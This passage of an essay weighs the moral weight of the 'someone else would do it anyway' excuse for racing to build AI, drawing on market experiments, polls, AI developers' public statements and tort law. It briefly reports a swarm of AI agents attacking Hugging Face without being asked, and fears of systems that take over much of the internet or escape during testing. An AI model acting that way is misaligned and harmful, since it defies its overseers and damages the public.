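Ziegler, Romagnoli and Offerman's *Morals in Multi-Unit Markets* studied conditions closer to those of a competitive industry. Each trade in its experimental markets earned the traders money and cancelled a donation to UNICEF for measles vaccines. In one market, each participant could trade one unit, and in a second, up to three. In a third, any participant could serve the whole market, so a trader who declined to trade left the profit to someone else and saved no vaccines.

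Near the end of trading, each remaining deal earned almost nothing but still cancelled a vaccine donation. In the single-unit market, 16 percent of participants tried to make such deals, and in the three-unit market 32 percent did. In the market where everyone was replaceable, 83 percent tried, and participants traded about as much as we would expect if they didn't care about the vaccines.

A few ruthless traders alone could have produced that total, so the researchers also ran the third market with people whose earlier choices showed that they cared moderately about the donations. These people traded just as much. In another version, the researchers told some participants about earlier sessions in which many people had traded, and those participants traded more. Both results suggest that decent people were using the excuse, not merely losing trades to ruthless ones.

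People found trading slightly less objectionable than taking money in a private decision, but about equally objectionable in all three markets. In the third market, they traded even though they still thought it was wrong.

Bartling and Özdemir (2023), in *The limits to moral erosion in markets*, reached a more hopeful conclusion. In their experiments too, some participants could excuse taking a selfish option on the grounds that someone else would take it if they refused. A 2017 version of the paper stated that people don't use this excuse when a social norm condemns the selfish act, but are more inclined to use it when no such norm exists. The published version says only that the data are consistent with a clear norm limiting the excuse.

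These results are hard to reconcile, because participants in the study by Ziegler and colleagues also had a norm against the selfish choice. Of 1,022 participants, 841 called it inappropriate to take €1 for oneself when the money could have become a €1.50 donation. Perhaps a norm that holds in a single decision breaks down after many rounds of watching others profit. If the more hopeful result is right, the excuse should do the most damage in an industry that has not agreed on what is wrong, and AI developers disagree about whether racing is wrong.

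### Asking the public

Polls on AI mostly ask how fast companies should develop it, and the wording matters a good deal. In the spring of 2025, Gallup asked 3,128 American adults to choose between keeping rules for AI safety and data security, even if AI then develops more slowly, and developing AI as quickly as possible, even if that means fewer such rules. Eighty percent chose the first and 9 percent the second. The only drawback of the rules that the question mentions is slower development. It leaves out that patients might wait longer for a cure, or that a foreign rival might take the lead.

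The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, published a survey of 2,000 American adults that October. Sixty-four percent thought superhuman AI should not be developed until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed. That figure includes both people who want a ban and people who would accept superhuman AI if it passed a good enough test.

AI researchers were more divided when asked a more neutral question. The research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 of them in autumn 2023 and asked which rate of progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about the future. About 35 percent chose a slower rate than the current one, 38 percent chose a faster one, and the rest chose no change. The researchers differ from the public in what they know and in what they have to gain, so we can't attribute the whole contrast to the wording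 of the questions. They also answered before the incidents and pauses of 2026.

None of these three questions is about blame. Someone can want the whole industry to slow down without thinking the leading company has done anything wrong, much as a driver can want a lower speed limit without condemning people who drive at the current one.

In *Excuse My Behavior*, Danzer and Holzmann (2025) directly tested the effect of wording, using consumer choices that cause carbon emissions. They surveyed 2,414 people, chosen to represent the German population. One choice was between a flight from Munich to Paris, which cost €85 and emitted 180 kilograms of carbon dioxide, and a train ticket, which cost €110 and emitted 24 kilograms. Participants who chose the flight could receive the €25 difference, and choosing the train could lead to a donation that offset the extra emissions.

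Some participants learned only that seats were still available and that both the plane and the train would run. Others also read that "if you don't take the flight, someone else might take it instead". A third group read that if they didn't fly, a seat might stay empty. In the preliminary results, both excuses made people more likely to choose the flight and to think that selfish choices were common and acceptable. The excuse about the empty seat had the larger effect, even though it depends on nobody else taking the seat. A company that already owns expensive AI chips could make either excuse for using them.

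### Whether the findings discredit the distinction

Some writers think that experiments like these undermine the distinction between doing and allowing harm. Spranca and colleagues argue that people apply a sensible rule too widely. Harmful acts usually involve more malice and effort than harmful omissions, so we learn to judge them more severely. We still do so when malice and effort are equal, like a pupil who learns that the area of a parallelogram is base times height and uses the same formula for a trapezoid. The mistake is also convenient, because if we are responsible only for what we do, we needn't worry about the people we fail to help.

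Their medical experiment gives this some support. In it, an infection has a 20 percent chance of causing brain damage, and a treatment that prevents the infection has a 15 percent chance of causing the same damage. People rated doing nothing above the treatment in 13 percent of comparisons. When the researchers swapped the figures, so that doing nothing was safer, people preferred the treatment in only 2 percent of comparisons. It is hard to see what principle could justify a patient in choosing the greater risk to herself.

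But most people got the medical case right, and the other cases don't show a mistake unless we assume that acts and omissions with the same intentions and results are equally bad. Spranca and colleagues say that they assume this. A follower of Foot would conclude from the same answers that most of the students had understood something about morality.

A second argument starts from an experiment by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky that *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* describes. A disease is expected to kill 600 people. Participants chose between a programme that would save 200 and one with a one-third chance of saving everybody and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody, and 72 percent chose the first. When the researchers instead described the first programme as one under which 400 people would die, only 22 percent chose it. People seem to mind a loss more than a missed gain, and describing the same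 outcome differently can turn one into the other.

Critics such as Tamara Horowitz and Sinnott-Armstrong apply this to killing and letting die. A person we kill seems to lose something, while a person we fail to save seems only to miss a gain. If our intuitions respond only to that difference, they depend on how the case is described and are weak evidence about right and wrong. McDonald, Graves and colleagues note in *Valence framing effects on moral judgments* that such effects have often led people to doubt whether moral judgements are reliable.

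Frances Kamm replies with a case in which everybody faces a loss. Poisonous snakes will overrun a town in a few hours and kill anyone without protection. You are driving five healthy people to hospital for the antidote, and you can arrive in time only by driving over a healthy person who is blocking the road. All six stand to lose a life they now have, but it still seems wrong to drive over the one. So the difference between losses and missed gains can't explain everything. Baron and Ritov provide some experimental support in *Reference points and omission bias*. They varied the starting point separately from whether an act or an omission led to the worse result, and people always thought the harmful act was worse than the harmful omission.

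Kamm also argues that we can't choose the starting point to suit ourselves. To tell doing from allowing, she says, we should compare what happened with what would have happened if the agent had not intervened. She makes an exception for cases of overdetermination, where something else would have been enough to cause the same result.

The exception covers the situation AI developers say they are in. Kamm's comparison works if Delta's nearest rival was two months behind, but not if the rival would have released an equally dangerous system on the same day. The phrase "AI is coming regardless" makes these situations sound alike. It also makes it easy to see any delay as a bonus nobody had a right to expect, but we could equally well see haste as a loss of time people were going to have.

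Colombo thinks that Kamm's confidence about the starting point depends on already accepting a particular account of doing and allowing. Still, she thinks our intuitions may be trustworthy in general even if wording affects them in borderline cases, much as we can tell day from night although people disagree about when dusk ends. In later work, she suggests that the distinction between doing and allowing harm is a useful rule of thumb for finding people who are especially responsible for a harm. It is reliable in standard cases, but less so in unusual or vaguely described ones.

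That seems the most reasonable view, and it means that intuition is a much better guide to some questions about AI than to others. If a company's own system kills people, the case is similar enough to ordinary ones that we can trust our reaction that the company did harm. A case in which a company shortened the time that strangers had to finish a safeguard is unusual and vague, so a strong reaction either way deserves less trust.

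### Excuses that pay

The experiments on markets raise the opposite worry, that people excuse harmful conduct when they profit from it, though they would otherwise condemn it. If so, we should be more suspicious of the excuse than of the original judgement. The traders who cancelled vaccines still said that it was wrong, and the excuse that somebody else would do it anyway became popular only where it let them keep the money. So when many people in an industry accept this excuse, that is poor evidence that it is a good one.

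A student who took €10 because she thought the mice would die regardless may have found that belief convenient, but it was almost certainly true. The experiments can't establish whether that justified taking the money. Falk and colleagues quote Andrew Fastow, who went to prison for hiding Enron's losses as its chief financial officer, rejecting a similar excuse. He said that the company would have found someone else if he had refused, but that this was no more an excuse than it would be for murder.

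People who sincerely excuse themselves by saying that their own restraint would be futile should welcome a rule that binds everyone, but Holzmann (2026) found little sign of this. He made participants feel more replaceable as consumers and then asked them to vote on a carbon price. Their support fell by five percentage points if the revenue would go into the general state budget, and did not fall under the two other uses of the revenue. The experiment was about shoppers and carbon, but it is a reason not to assume that companies which blame the AI race will support a rule to end it.

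## How AI developers have justified going ahead

AI developers have often explained in public why they carry on, and their excuses are much the same as those that experimenters gave to students and shoppers. These statements are poor evidence of motive, because nearly everyone who makes one has a job, a company or a reputation to protect. But they do show what the speakers knew about the danger and what else they thought they could do.

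### A physicist who left

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist working in England, realised in 1939 that an atomic bomb might be possible. He hated the idea, but he feared that German scientists would build one, and thought that only the threat of retaliation would stop Hitler from using it. Early in 1944 he went to Los Alamos to work on the Manhattan Project, the American-led effort to build the bomb. When he learned late that year that the Germans had given up trying to build one, he asked to leave. Historians usually describe him as the only scientist who quit the project on moral grounds.

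In an essay published in 1985, Rotblat recalled why his colleagues stayed on the Manhattan Project after the German threat had gone. The most common reason was curiosity about whether the bomb would work. Others thought it would save American lives in the war against Japan, and some agreed with him but feared for their careers. Most of them hardly noticed that their reasons had changed since they joined.

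Rotblat's reason for joining the Manhattan Project was unusually easy to check because it depended on one rival, Germany. When Germany was no longer pursuing a bomb, he no longer had an excuse. AI developers rarely name a single rival. OpenAI can point to Google, Anthropic can point to OpenAI, and all of them can point to China, so no single piece of news would show that the excuse no longer held. Developers who rely on it ought to say in advance what would make them stop.

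Rotblat's departure from the Manhattan Project did not slow work on the bomb. He agreed not to tell his colleagues why he was leaving and let them think he was worried about his wife in Poland, so his departure gave nobody else a reason to reconsider taking part.

### Promises to stop

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI argued that it could not influence the outcome of artificial general intelligence (AGI) by advocacy alone and had to be at the cutting edge. It defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. OpenAI also worried that the last stage of development might become a race "without time for adequate safety precautions". It therefore said that if a project that shared its values and cared about safety came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and help it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance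 that the other project would succeed within two years.

In its Charter, which was still on its website in 2025, OpenAI promises to stop competing with a careful rival that is about to build AGI first, and to help it instead. This promise is narrower than it seems, because neither company would have to give way when two are level, as OpenAI and Anthropic were for much of 2026. OpenAI also decides for itself whether a rival is careful enough to help.

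In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), OpenAI said it would act as if the risks were existential, and gave two reasons for going ahead. The first was that the benefits were too great for society to stop development forever. That is true, but few critics ask for that, since most want a delay. The second was that releasing a series of gradually stronger systems would give people time to adapt and avoid having only one chance to get things right. That is a good argument for releasing systems in small steps, but it doesn't show that the steps should follow one another quickly.

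Anthropic gave a different reason in *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023). Its researchers thought that much of the work needed to make AI safe could be done only on the most capable models, so a company that cared about safety had to build them. Anthropic added that it generally did not publish its capabilities work, to avoid speeding up progress. The argument for studying advanced models still holds, and is probably stronger now that the models do more worth studying. Anthropic has kept less closely to its aim of not speeding up progress. By November 2026 Amodei was arguing that Anthropic does more good when it leads, because it can then push other companies to adopt better practices, which he calls a "race to the top". For example, when a candidate accepts a job, he asks her to tell the companies she turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices persuaded her, and he has found that they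 soon take an interest in that practice.

Amodei admits in a footnote that a company can also influence other developers to some extent from behind the leader. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic could therefore have stayed slightly behind and accepted somewhat less influence. He adds that Anthropic's example encourages others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better practices.

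Anthropic made its clearest promise in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, when it promised to pause training if its safety measures could not keep up with its models. In January 2026, Amodei wrote that "we are considerably closer to real danger in 2026 than we were in 2023" (SiliconANGLE, 2026). The next month, Anthropic adopted version 3.0 of the policy, which dropped the pledge. The company reasoned that if a careful developer stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace and the world might be less safe.

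That may well be right, and nobody should keep a promise if doing so would only make things worse. But Anthropic knew it had many rivals when it made the promise. A promise to pause is also most useful when pausing would hurt the company, and a promise to pause only with a comfortable lead applies when pausing would hurt it least. If officials or researchers had planned on Anthropic stopping, dropping the pledge removed a barrier they had reason to rely on. Anthropic later offered to slow down if every rival did the same, which Tech Trenches called "a pledge that never has to be kept" because at least one rival would always refuse.

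### Joe Carlsmith's reasons

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has published a frank defence of his decision to work at one of these companies. He spent nearly seven years at Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder, studying how AI might lead to catastrophe, and in November 2025 he joined Anthropic to help design Claude's character. He thinks the technology that Anthropic and its rivals are building has a "double-digit" percentage chance of destroying humanity's entire future. He wrote that Anthropic itself has a serious chance of causing human extinction or playing an important part in it, and that everyone who works there should face that.

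Carlsmith also rejects developers' favorite excuse, that cures and economic growth justify the present risk of building superintelligence. He thinks they probably don't justify it even for someone who cares only about people alive today, since those people would also benefit from waiting at least a few years while safety research advanced. (In Bostrom's model, too, waiting for years is best in some cases.) Carlsmith thinks the only viable justification for trying to build superintelligence is that somebody else might build it instead. He adds that people can misuse this argument, for instance if they really just want to be part of the action.

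He also does not think any company has an adequate plan. He had spent much of the previous year working out the most promising one he could find, and it depended on either luck or AI systems solving the problem. In his view, a wiser and better-coordinated world would not allow any company, including Anthropic, to go ahead on that basis.

In explaining why he joined Anthropic, Carlsmith separates two questions that people often confuse. The first is whether Anthropic does more harm than good. He thinks it probably does more good, because a leading company can do things that outsiders can't easily do, such as testing safety methods on the newest models, publishing evidence of alarming behaviour and supporting regulation with some authority. He likes the industry less when he imagines it without Anthropic. But he is less sure than he would like to be, and he notes that the comparison must account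 for what Anthropic's staff would otherwise be doing. He is also wary of any story in which the company does the right thing at a crippling cost to its business.

The other question is whether a particular person may work there. Carlsmith says that, as a first approximation, an employee strengthens whatever her employer is doing, so if the company does harm, she should expect to do harm too. But her own work may counteract that harm. A toxicologist at a pesticide company might get its worst product withdrawn, and it would be odd to tell her she should have stayed away because the company was harmful. He therefore thinks some people are right to do safety work even at companies he considers worse than Anthropic.

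This distinction is sound. It allows that a good person may work for a harmful company, but it also means that an engineer who does nothing except make models more capable can't defend herself by pointing out that Anthropic does more good than harm overall. Carlsmith's own job needs a separate defence too. He raises the main objection himself, which is that most of the danger may come from systems that disobey their instructions, in which case writing better instructions will not help much.

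#### The prisoner's dilemma

Some people think that Anthropic should stop even if its rivals don't, because the AI race is a prisoner's dilemma. In the standard version, each of two players does better by racing, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if both held back. Some decision theorists say that if the players reason so similarly that both will make the same decision, each should hold back, since she is in effect choosing for both. If AI companies are alike in this way, Anthropic should act on the policy that it wants all of them to follow.

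Carlsmith replies that the companies aren't alike. Some current and potential competitors say things that suggest they would go ahead whatever anyone else did. Anthropic's decision doesn't indicate what they would decide, so it would not be choosing for them by holding back.

That seems right about companies that would ignore everyone else, but it doesn't settle what Anthropic should do about the rest. Suppose three companies are level and each would stop if the other two did, while a fourth, which will never stop, is eight months behind. If the three stop, they may still delay the capability by up to eight months. Carlsmith could accept this, because he believes that Anthropic should be ready to join a coordinated effort, and that a time may come when it should drop out alone.

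#### His critics

Readers of his post pressed him on when that time would come. One quoted an interview in which Holden Karnofsky, who also works at Anthropic, gave his own opinion. Karnofsky said he would stop if a model could do unlimited harm and showed clear signs of wanting to. In unclear cases, his decision would depend on what stopping would achieve, since it might persuade governments and rivals that the danger was serious, or they might laugh and carry on.

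It is sensible to ask how politicians and competitors would react if a developer stopped, but the question is a poor test for someone who would prefer to continue. Rotblat needed to know whether Germany was building a bomb, whereas Karnofsky needs a forecast of those reactions, and a person with reasons to continue can always find the forecast discouraging.

Other readers objected to Carlsmith's shares in the company. One thought that anyone who evaluates Claude should first make sure they won't lose a fortune if the evaluation goes badly. Carlsmith agreed that the conflict of interest was real. He decided to accept the shares for now, partly to give money away and partly for his own security and his family. He would give them up later if he changed his mind. An Anthropic employee said he hardly thought about the value of his own shares when he argued for something costly. A critic answered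 that people don't notice everything that influences them. The experiments with mice and vaccines support the critic, since participants were most willing to use an excuse when it let them keep the money.

One reader defended the shares by arguing that a warning may persuade colleagues inside the company better if it comes from someone who will lose money along with them. This is plausible, but the shares also make that person less likely to give the warning.

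The hardest criticism to answer is political. Carlsmith wrote that no private company should be in a position to impose this risk on everyone. One reader observed that many Anthropic employees seem to agree, but that the company's lobbying doesn't seem to reflect this. Another asked why Carlsmith had not signed a public statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agreed it was safe and the public supported it. Carlsmith replied that he was unsure what kind of public support a safe technology should need, and that he might still sign. If the only justification for building superintelligence is that others will, then a large part of the duty of someone in his position is to work to stop everyone from building it.

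### Taking the job in order to limit the damage

In *Debate*, Ben and Lawrence argued about such jobs on LessWrong, a web forum where people often discuss the dangers of AI. They took sides at random and spent less than two hours on the exchange, so their statements don't show what either believes.

Ben argued that working on AI development is sometimes ethical. A person might have a specific way to avert the danger, as some engineers on the Manhattan Project made the bomb safer to handle, and he thought even a 10 percent chance of success would justify taking part. Someone might also join to limit the damage and resign in public protest if the company went too far, or to become senior enough to warn the public with authority. Finally, he argued that it may be better for decent people to hold power than to leave it to others, but he doubted that this applied where the risk was extinction,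 because employees who secretly opposed a terrible project would still be helping to carry it out.

Lawrence accepted most of this in principle but denied that it happened much in practice. He thought fewer than ten of the thousands of people who had joined these companies citing safety fitted any of Ben's descriptions. He argued that pay and friendship make it hard to think clearly, that safety work shifts towards whatever sells, and that people who plan to use their influence later tend to wait for a better occasion. He offered no data for his figure, and people who quietly prevent a mistake are hard to count. But his argument gives applicants a good reason to distrust their own case for joining, because nearly all of them will think they are exceptions.

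Ben suggested that, as a safeguard, a new employee could appoint three outsiders to question her every three months and agree to resign if two of them told her to. She could also publish a list of things that would make her leave. If the company refused to hire her on those terms, she would have learned something useful about it. Lawrence doubted that anyone would do this. Carlsmith took weaker precautions. He agreed with Anthropic that he could write freely about AI, apart from his work there, and he planned to keep talking to people who disagreed with him, but he gave nobody the power to tell him to leave.

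They also disagreed about alternatives. Lawrence pointed to independent research, government jobs and organisations that test AI models, some of which struggled to hire because companies paid so much more. Ben thought there were too few such places, so most people who turned down an AI company would work for another technology or trading firm. If Ben is right, refusing does little direct good. But someone who can earn a comfortable living elsewhere is still free to refuse, which was not really true of George, the chemist with small children and no other work.

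A commenter complained that both had ignored the danger of leaving the field to a worse group. He noted that the scientists who built the atomic bomb did not know that Germany was nowhere near having one, and said that in their place he would have joined the project. This is a reasonable defence of joining, but it does not justify those who stayed at Los Alamos after learning this about Germany. People at AI companies who rely on the same defence have to keep checking how close their more reckless rivals are.

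### The calls to slow down in 2026

In July 2026 employees of AI companies published an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. Amodei took up the phrase in September and gave two reasons why he had become convinced that companies must slow down. AI systems had begun to speed up the development of their successors (recursive self-improvement), and in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, without being asked to. Amodei feared that within six to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over much of the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. This is a far more definite statement of what he knew than a general remark that AI is dangerous.

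He wanted outside evaluators working inside each company, then common limits among companies in democratic countries, and finally an agreement with states such as China, but he did not propose stopping development. Anthropic committed to doing the first by itself. According to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*, he favoured checkpoints, under which a model that reached a certain level of capability could go no further until its developer had shown it was safe. He also thought companies might need exemptions from competition law before they could agree on such measures.

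Slashdot's *Altman Considers Slowing Down AI Development* (2026), citing a Bloomberg report, says that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had already told his staff that the company was open to slowing down alongside other leading developers. He endorsed Amodei's proposal and promised that OpenAI would also admit evaluators. In a longer statement, quoted in Free Press Journal's *We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity*, he said that pacing did not mean stopping, but that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness". He also thought that companies could begin without waiting for new laws or exemptions. If he meant this, he gave up much of the excuse that competition leaves him no choice.

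Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, also agreed, but Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he expected research to continue while companies held back new capabilities from the public. That would protect people from misuse for a time, but it would do little about a system that escaped during training or testing, one of the dangers that had alarmed Amodei.

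#### Zuckerberg's refusal

Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, rejected a coordinated slowdown. He argued that each company has a duty and an incentive to go only as fast as it safely can, because customers don't want agents that disobey them and courts can make companies pay for harm (Mathur, 2026, *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls*). Meta had delayed its Muse model by several months to work on safety and security, without asking anyone else to wait.

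Zuckerberg's position is in one way more demanding than Amodei's, since a company that claims it can always slow down alone can't blame its speed on others. But the incentives he mentions are weakest for the worst dangers, because no court will award damages after a catastrophe that kills everyone. Punto Informatico's *Mark Zuckerberg* also reports that in August he had argued that any policy which delayed American models by even a month could seriously harm American leadership. He did not quite contradict himself, since such a policy would hold back every American company and Meta's delay affected only Meta. But his objection to the policy is that foreign rivals would gain, which is the same excuse about competition applied to a country instead of a company.

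By October Meta's models had reached the frontier, and Forlini (2026), in *Meta’s Muse models reach the AI frontier*, argued that this ended any hope of pacing AI development, because a joint effort fails if one party won't take part. In the example of three companies and a fourth that refuses to take part, the fourth had now caught up, so restraint by the other three would gain little time unless a government could bind all four.

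Developers could ask for a binding rule but could not make one themselves, and governments were not eager to make one. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* describes how President Trump dismissed a slowdown and how the Chinese newspaper *Global Times* called Amodei's proposal an attempt to hold China back.

#### People who resigned

Alberto, a commentator, also had the impression that worry about AI had become mainstream after the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and publicly explained why. Lawrence, too, could think of hardly anyone who had done much good from inside except Daniel Kokotajlo, who is best known for leaving. Kokotajlo resigned from OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, although he expected this to cost him shares that made up most of his family's wealth. The publicity led OpenAI to drop such terms.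 Rotblat's silent departure had no comparable effect at the time, so what people say when they leave may matter more than the work they stop doing.

#### A fortnight's wait

The calls became more specific in November. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that companies agree not to pass certain limits until they could understand and monitor their systems better. The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development* notes that he did not say what the first limit should be or when it should apply. In an essay published on 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gave up human control, and that every leading company should promise the same, according to Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*.

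Unlike Anthropic's revised policy, this promise doesn't depend on what rivals do. Its weakness is that OpenAI itself would decide whether control was at risk. Mowshowitz has a similar complaint about Amodei's assurance that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Mowshowitz sees no explanation of how Amodei would find this out or why Amodei would then stop.

On the same day, Amodei announced that Anthropic would wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it to make future models more capable. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that he wanted the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. He said that Anthropic might lengthen its own wait over time, and that even a short one would prevent a new model from being used immediately to build its successor.

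After Amodei's first essay, Häggström compared him to someone driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 kilometres an hour who offers to slow down to 50 when he ought to stop. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), Häggström decided that a slowdown to 85 would have been a more accurate comparison.

A rough calculation supports him. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, had just found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. At that rate, Anthropic would lose about one week of progress if it went two weeks without that help. It would lose less in practice, because its researchers can keep using older models in the meantime. The wait would matter more if each new model were a much better researcher than the last, as Amodei fears. The six-week delay to Anthropic's next training run is a larger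 sacrifice, and he said that no incident had prompted it.

### Asking for a rule while carrying on

Critics found this absurd. In *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, Landymore (2026) sarcastically wished that someone could do something about it. The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman* cites a Washington Post report that OpenAI and Anthropic kept releasing advanced models after calling for a slowdown. Tech Trenches observed that Anthropic released one ten days after Amodei's September essay. Anthropic released another two models ten days before it listed its shares.

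But it isn't always hypocritical to ask for a rule while doing what it would forbid. Suppose several dye works discharge the same solvent into a river and people downstream fall ill. Any owner who bought filters alone would be ruined, so one owner campaigns for a law requiring them all to buy filters. She is less to blame than an owner who knows just as much and keeps quiet, and much less than one who pays a lobbyist to oppose the law. She is more to blame than an owner who has good reason to think the solvent is harmless.

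The campaign therefore makes her look better or worse depending on whom we compare her with. It shows that she knows about the danger, which makes her conduct harder to excuse. But she would know just as much if she said nothing, and blaming her more for speaking would give every other owner a reason to keep quiet. So calling for a slowdown doesn't in itself make a developer more blameworthy.

Her campaign reduces her share of the blame for the missing law, but she still puts solvent in the river, and the people who drink the water have the same complaint against her as against her neighbours. If doing harm needs a stronger justification than allowing it, she needs that stronger justification for every day she keeps the works open.

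How much she reduces it depends on what else she does. If a cheap filter would remove a third of the solvent, we would expect her to fit it at once. By the same reasoning, Anthropic has to explain why it can manage 14 days by itself but not 60. It may have a good reason, such as losing ground to OpenAI, but it would have to state that reason and let outsiders check it. OpenAI's pause in September and Anthropic's postponed training run are better evidence of sincerity than any essay, because each company gave something up.

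It also matters whether she really wants the law. Mowshowitz repeats the writer Scott Alexander's request that Amodei say whether he would favour an indefinite pause if everybody took part. Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", and gives three reasons: authoritarian states might build AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes that AI can be built safely. Only the first would disappear if everyone stopped, so his defence doesn't rest mainly on what rivals would do. Carlsmith, who works for him, thinks that the benefits don't justify the risk as things stand. If Carlsmith is right, Amodei's call for a slower race excuses only part of what he is doing, since he would want to go on building even if the race were over.

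The same call excuses an engineer who signs an open letter more than it excuses a chief executive, because only the chief executive can postpone the next training run.

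## How courts divide responsibility for diffuse harm

Unless governments adopt the binding rules that some developers ask for, people injured by AI will have to rely mainly on tort law, which decides when one person must pay for harm to another. Defendants have long argued in court that their share of the harm was tiny, that it would have happened anyway, or that nobody can prove who caused it. But judges also consider who can afford to pay and what will make others more careful, so their decisions are not based only on blame.

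### The ordinary rules

Courts in England and the United States generally recognise no duty to rescue a stranger. In 1959 the Supreme Court of Pennsylvania rejected a widow's claim against a man who, she said, had taunted her husband into jumping into a deep, water-filled trench and then let him drown. A person may have a duty to help if he is responsible for the victim, as a parent is, or if he created the danger. The exception for creating the danger could apply to Delta once its method has spread.

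Someone who acts carelessly usually has to pay for a harm only if it would not have happened without his carelessness. In an English case from the 1960s, a hospital doctor sent a vomiting man home without examining him, and the man died of arsenic poisoning. The doctor was careless, but no treatment could have saved the man in time, so the hospital owed nothing.

Courts make an exception when two sufficient causes coincide. Suppose a camper carelessly starts a fire, lightning starts another, and the two merge and burn down a barn that either would have destroyed. The barn would have burned without the camper, but a jury may still find him liable under a rule that the Supreme Court of California quoted in *Summers v. Tice* (1948). Under a similar rule, three AI companies that released equally dangerous systems on the same day could not each escape liability by pointing to the others.

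Delta's usual situation is different, because its rival's system doesn't exist yet when Delta releases its own. A 1932 New Hampshire case is closer. A boy lost his balance on a bridge, grabbed an electricity company's live wire and died of the shock. The court held that the company could be liable for causing his death, but that if he would otherwise have fallen and been killed, the damages should reflect that it had taken only moments of life from him.

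On that approach, Delta would owe a victim damages for two months of life if the catastrophe would have killed her two months later anyway, but for all her remaining years if two more months of preparation would have saved her. Even in the first case, a court might not limit the damages to two months. If a careless rival would have caused the later death, the victim could have claimed against that rival, so the court has less reason to reduce what Delta owes.

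### Two hunters and one eye

In November 1945 Charles Summers was hunting quail with two men, Tice and Simonson. A bird flew up between them, and both men fired towards Summers, whom they could plainly see 75 yards away. One pellet hit his eye and another his lip. The eye injury accounted for most of the damages, but nobody could tell which man's gun had fired that pellet.

Normally, a claimant has to show that a particular defendant probably caused the injury. Summers could show only an even chance for each hunter, so under that rule he would have lost against both. The Supreme Court of California instead required each hunter to prove that he had not caused the injury. Neither could, so each was liable for the full amount, and the court left them to divide the cost. It reasoned that both had been careless and that otherwise both might escape liability, leaving Summers with nothing.

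One of the two men was therefore liable for an injury he had not caused. That seems fair enough as between him and Summers, since he had taken the same risk as the other hunter and only luck kept him from causing the injury. The rule would be much harder to defend if one of the hunters had been careful.

### Two hundred drug companies

The Supreme Court of California faced the problem again, on a larger scale, in *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980). Judith Sindell's mother had taken DES, a synthetic hormone prescribed to prevent miscarriage. Sindell developed a tumour, which she blamed on the drug. About 200 companies had made DES to the same formula, and after so many years she could not find out which had made her mother's pills.

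The court would not simply apply the rule about the hunters, because both hunters had been in court, whereas the company that harmed Sindell might not be among the few she had sued. Sindell also argued that the companies had acted together, since they used one another's tests and marketing methods. The court rejected this argument because it considered such copying common practice in industry. If copying were enough to prove joint action, almost any manufacturer would be liable for the defective products of all its competitors.

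Instead, the court ruled four to three that Sindell could sue companies that together had sold a substantial share of the drug. Each would pay damages in proportion to its market share unless it showed that it had not made the pills in question. One company had already left the case by proving that it made no DES until after Sindell was born.

Suppose a company sold 20 percent of the drug, and 1,000 daughters each suffer $1 million of harm. Under the ordinary rule, the company never pays, because in each case there is an 80 percent chance that somebody else made the pills. If it had to pay in full, like the hunters, it might pay $1 billion, although its own pills did only about $200 million of harm. Under the market-share rule, it pays each daughter $200,000, or $200 million in total. That is about as much harm as its pills did, although most of the daughters it pays were probably harmed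 by another company's pills.

The dissenting judges objected that a company might have to pay for a claimant's illness that it very likely had not caused. The majority replied that each company would pay for roughly as much harm as its own product had caused. New York's highest court went further in 1989. It held that a company that had sold DES for use in pregnancy must pay its share even if it could prove it had not made the pills a particular mother took. The court based liability on the risk each company had created for the public.

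### A power company and a glacier

Saúl Luciano Lliuya, a farmer and mountain guide, owns a house below a glacial lake in the Peruvian Andes. In 2015 he sued the German energy company RWE, arguing that its emissions had helped melt the glaciers above the lake, increasing the risk of a flood. He wanted RWE to pay a share of the cost of protection equal to its share of emissions. CMS's *Hamm Higher Regional Court dismisses Lliuya v RWE climate action* puts the cost of the protective works at €3.5 million and RWE's share at 0.38 percent, revised from 0.47. On those figures, RWE would owe about €13,000.

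According to Ashurst, the first court, in Essen, dismissed the claim because the danger would have remained without RWE's emissions. The Higher Regional Court of Hamm (2025) disagreed with this reasoning. Assuming that Lliuya's account of the facts was true, it reasoned that the danger would not have existed in the same concrete form without those emissions, because every fraction of a degree of warming makes the glaciers melt faster and further. A contributor could thus be a cause by making a danger greater, even if some danger would have existed without it.

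German law also requires that the act be of a kind that tends to produce such a result in the ordinary course of events. The judges thought that a well-informed energy producer could have foreseen global warming by the mid-1960s, and that a company of RWE's size had to keep up with the science. They rejected the argument that RWE's share was too small to count, because they thought it should be compared with the shares of other contributors. RWE ranked 23rd of 81 in the study Lliuya relied on, and its share was a little over a tenth of the largest emitter's.

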